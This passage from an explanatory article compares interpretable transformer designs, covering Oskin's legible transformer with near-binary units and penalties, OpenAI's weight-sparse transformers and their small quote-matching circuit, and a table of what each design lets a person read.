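*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) makes parts of every layer readable instead of only the last stage. In an ordinary feed-forward network, an internal unit can take almost any value, and the value has no fixed meaning. Each of Oskin's units starts from two numbers between 0 and 1, $A$ and $B$, where 0 means something is absent and 1 means it is present. Half of the units compute $A \times B$, which is high only when both numbers are high. The others compute $A \times (1 - B)$, which is high when $A$ is high and $B$ is low. The information that attention heads carry between positions has the same form.

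These numbers are easy to read only if they stay close to 0 or 1. Oskin first added a penalty of $v(1-v)$ for each value $v$, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at either end. Too much of this penalty ruined the model, because many units settled on one value and ignored the text. An identity helps to show why:

$$\text{average of } v(1-v) = \mu(1-\mu) - \text{variance}$$

Here $\mu$ is the unit's average value. For a given average, the penalty falls as the variance rises, so Oskin's term for it, "variance-minimizer", isn't quite right. The main problem is that the penalty doesn't separate useful detectors from dead units. A detector that is 1 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.5, a variance of 0.25 and a penalty of 0. A dead unit that is always 0 also has a penalty of 0. If a unit's values all lie between 0.2 and 0.4, the penalty pushes them all to 0.

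The solution was to add a second penalty on units whose values vary too little from token to token. In the resulting model, 78% of the $A$ and $B$ values in the feed-forward networks and 50% of the attention channels were decisive and still varied with the text. Oskin reports that the model performed as well as a conventional transformer.

Finding out when a unit responds is easier than saying what it contributes. Most feed-forward values responded selectively, but when Oskin translated their output into vocabulary, only about half corresponded to a recognisable category of words. Abstract ideas were the hardest to name, and the model spread them over many units.

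A further penalty discouraged units from being active at the same time. One concept that had involved 562 units then occupied a single unit, which a researcher could edit without disturbing much else. Explanations of individual predictions also became shorter. An ordinary transformer might add up about a thousand small contributions to predict one token, but in this model a short list covers most of them. For example, it might predict "than" because one unit detected a comparison and an attention head attended to the comparative adjective. Oskin notes that sharing units may help a model handle unfamiliar combinations of ideas, and hasn't yet measured what is lost without it.

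These lists take a reader further into the model than Steerling-8B's do, but they also leave part of the computation unexplained. Each $A$ and $B$ is a weighted sum of all the entries in the vector at that position, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. A reader can see that the comparison unit was active but would have to go back through those weights to find out why.

### Removing most of the connections

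In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each internal unit had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could without making it fail the task.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit that remained was small enough to describe completely:

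1. One unit in an early layer detects any quotation mark, and another tells single marks from double ones.
2. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it to the current position.
3. The copied signal raises the logit of the matching mark.

The circuit still worked when the researchers removed everything else, and the full model failed when they removed only the circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss.

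The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

### What each design lets a person read

| Design | What a person can read | What remains hard to read |
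|---|---|---|
| Counts and matches | The stored passages behind a probability | Why a neural network judged two passages similar |
| Steerling-8B | How much each named concept raised a logit | The unnamed concepts, the remainder and the layers that activated the concepts |
| Oskin's transformer | Which detectors were active and how they combined | Why a detector responded, and what many of them contribute |
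| Weight-sparse transformer | Every step of a narrow task | Anything outside the tasks that researchers have isolated |

Suppose each of these models correctly continued "37 × 24 =" with "888". The counting program could show the page where someone had written the calculation, but would probably fail on a calculation that nobody had written down. Steerling-8B could label the text as being about multiplication. Oskin's transformer could list the detectors that made "888" more likely, though some of them would have no names. In a weight-sparse transformer, researchers might be able to follow the multiplication itself, if they had the resources to train one that had learned to multiply.
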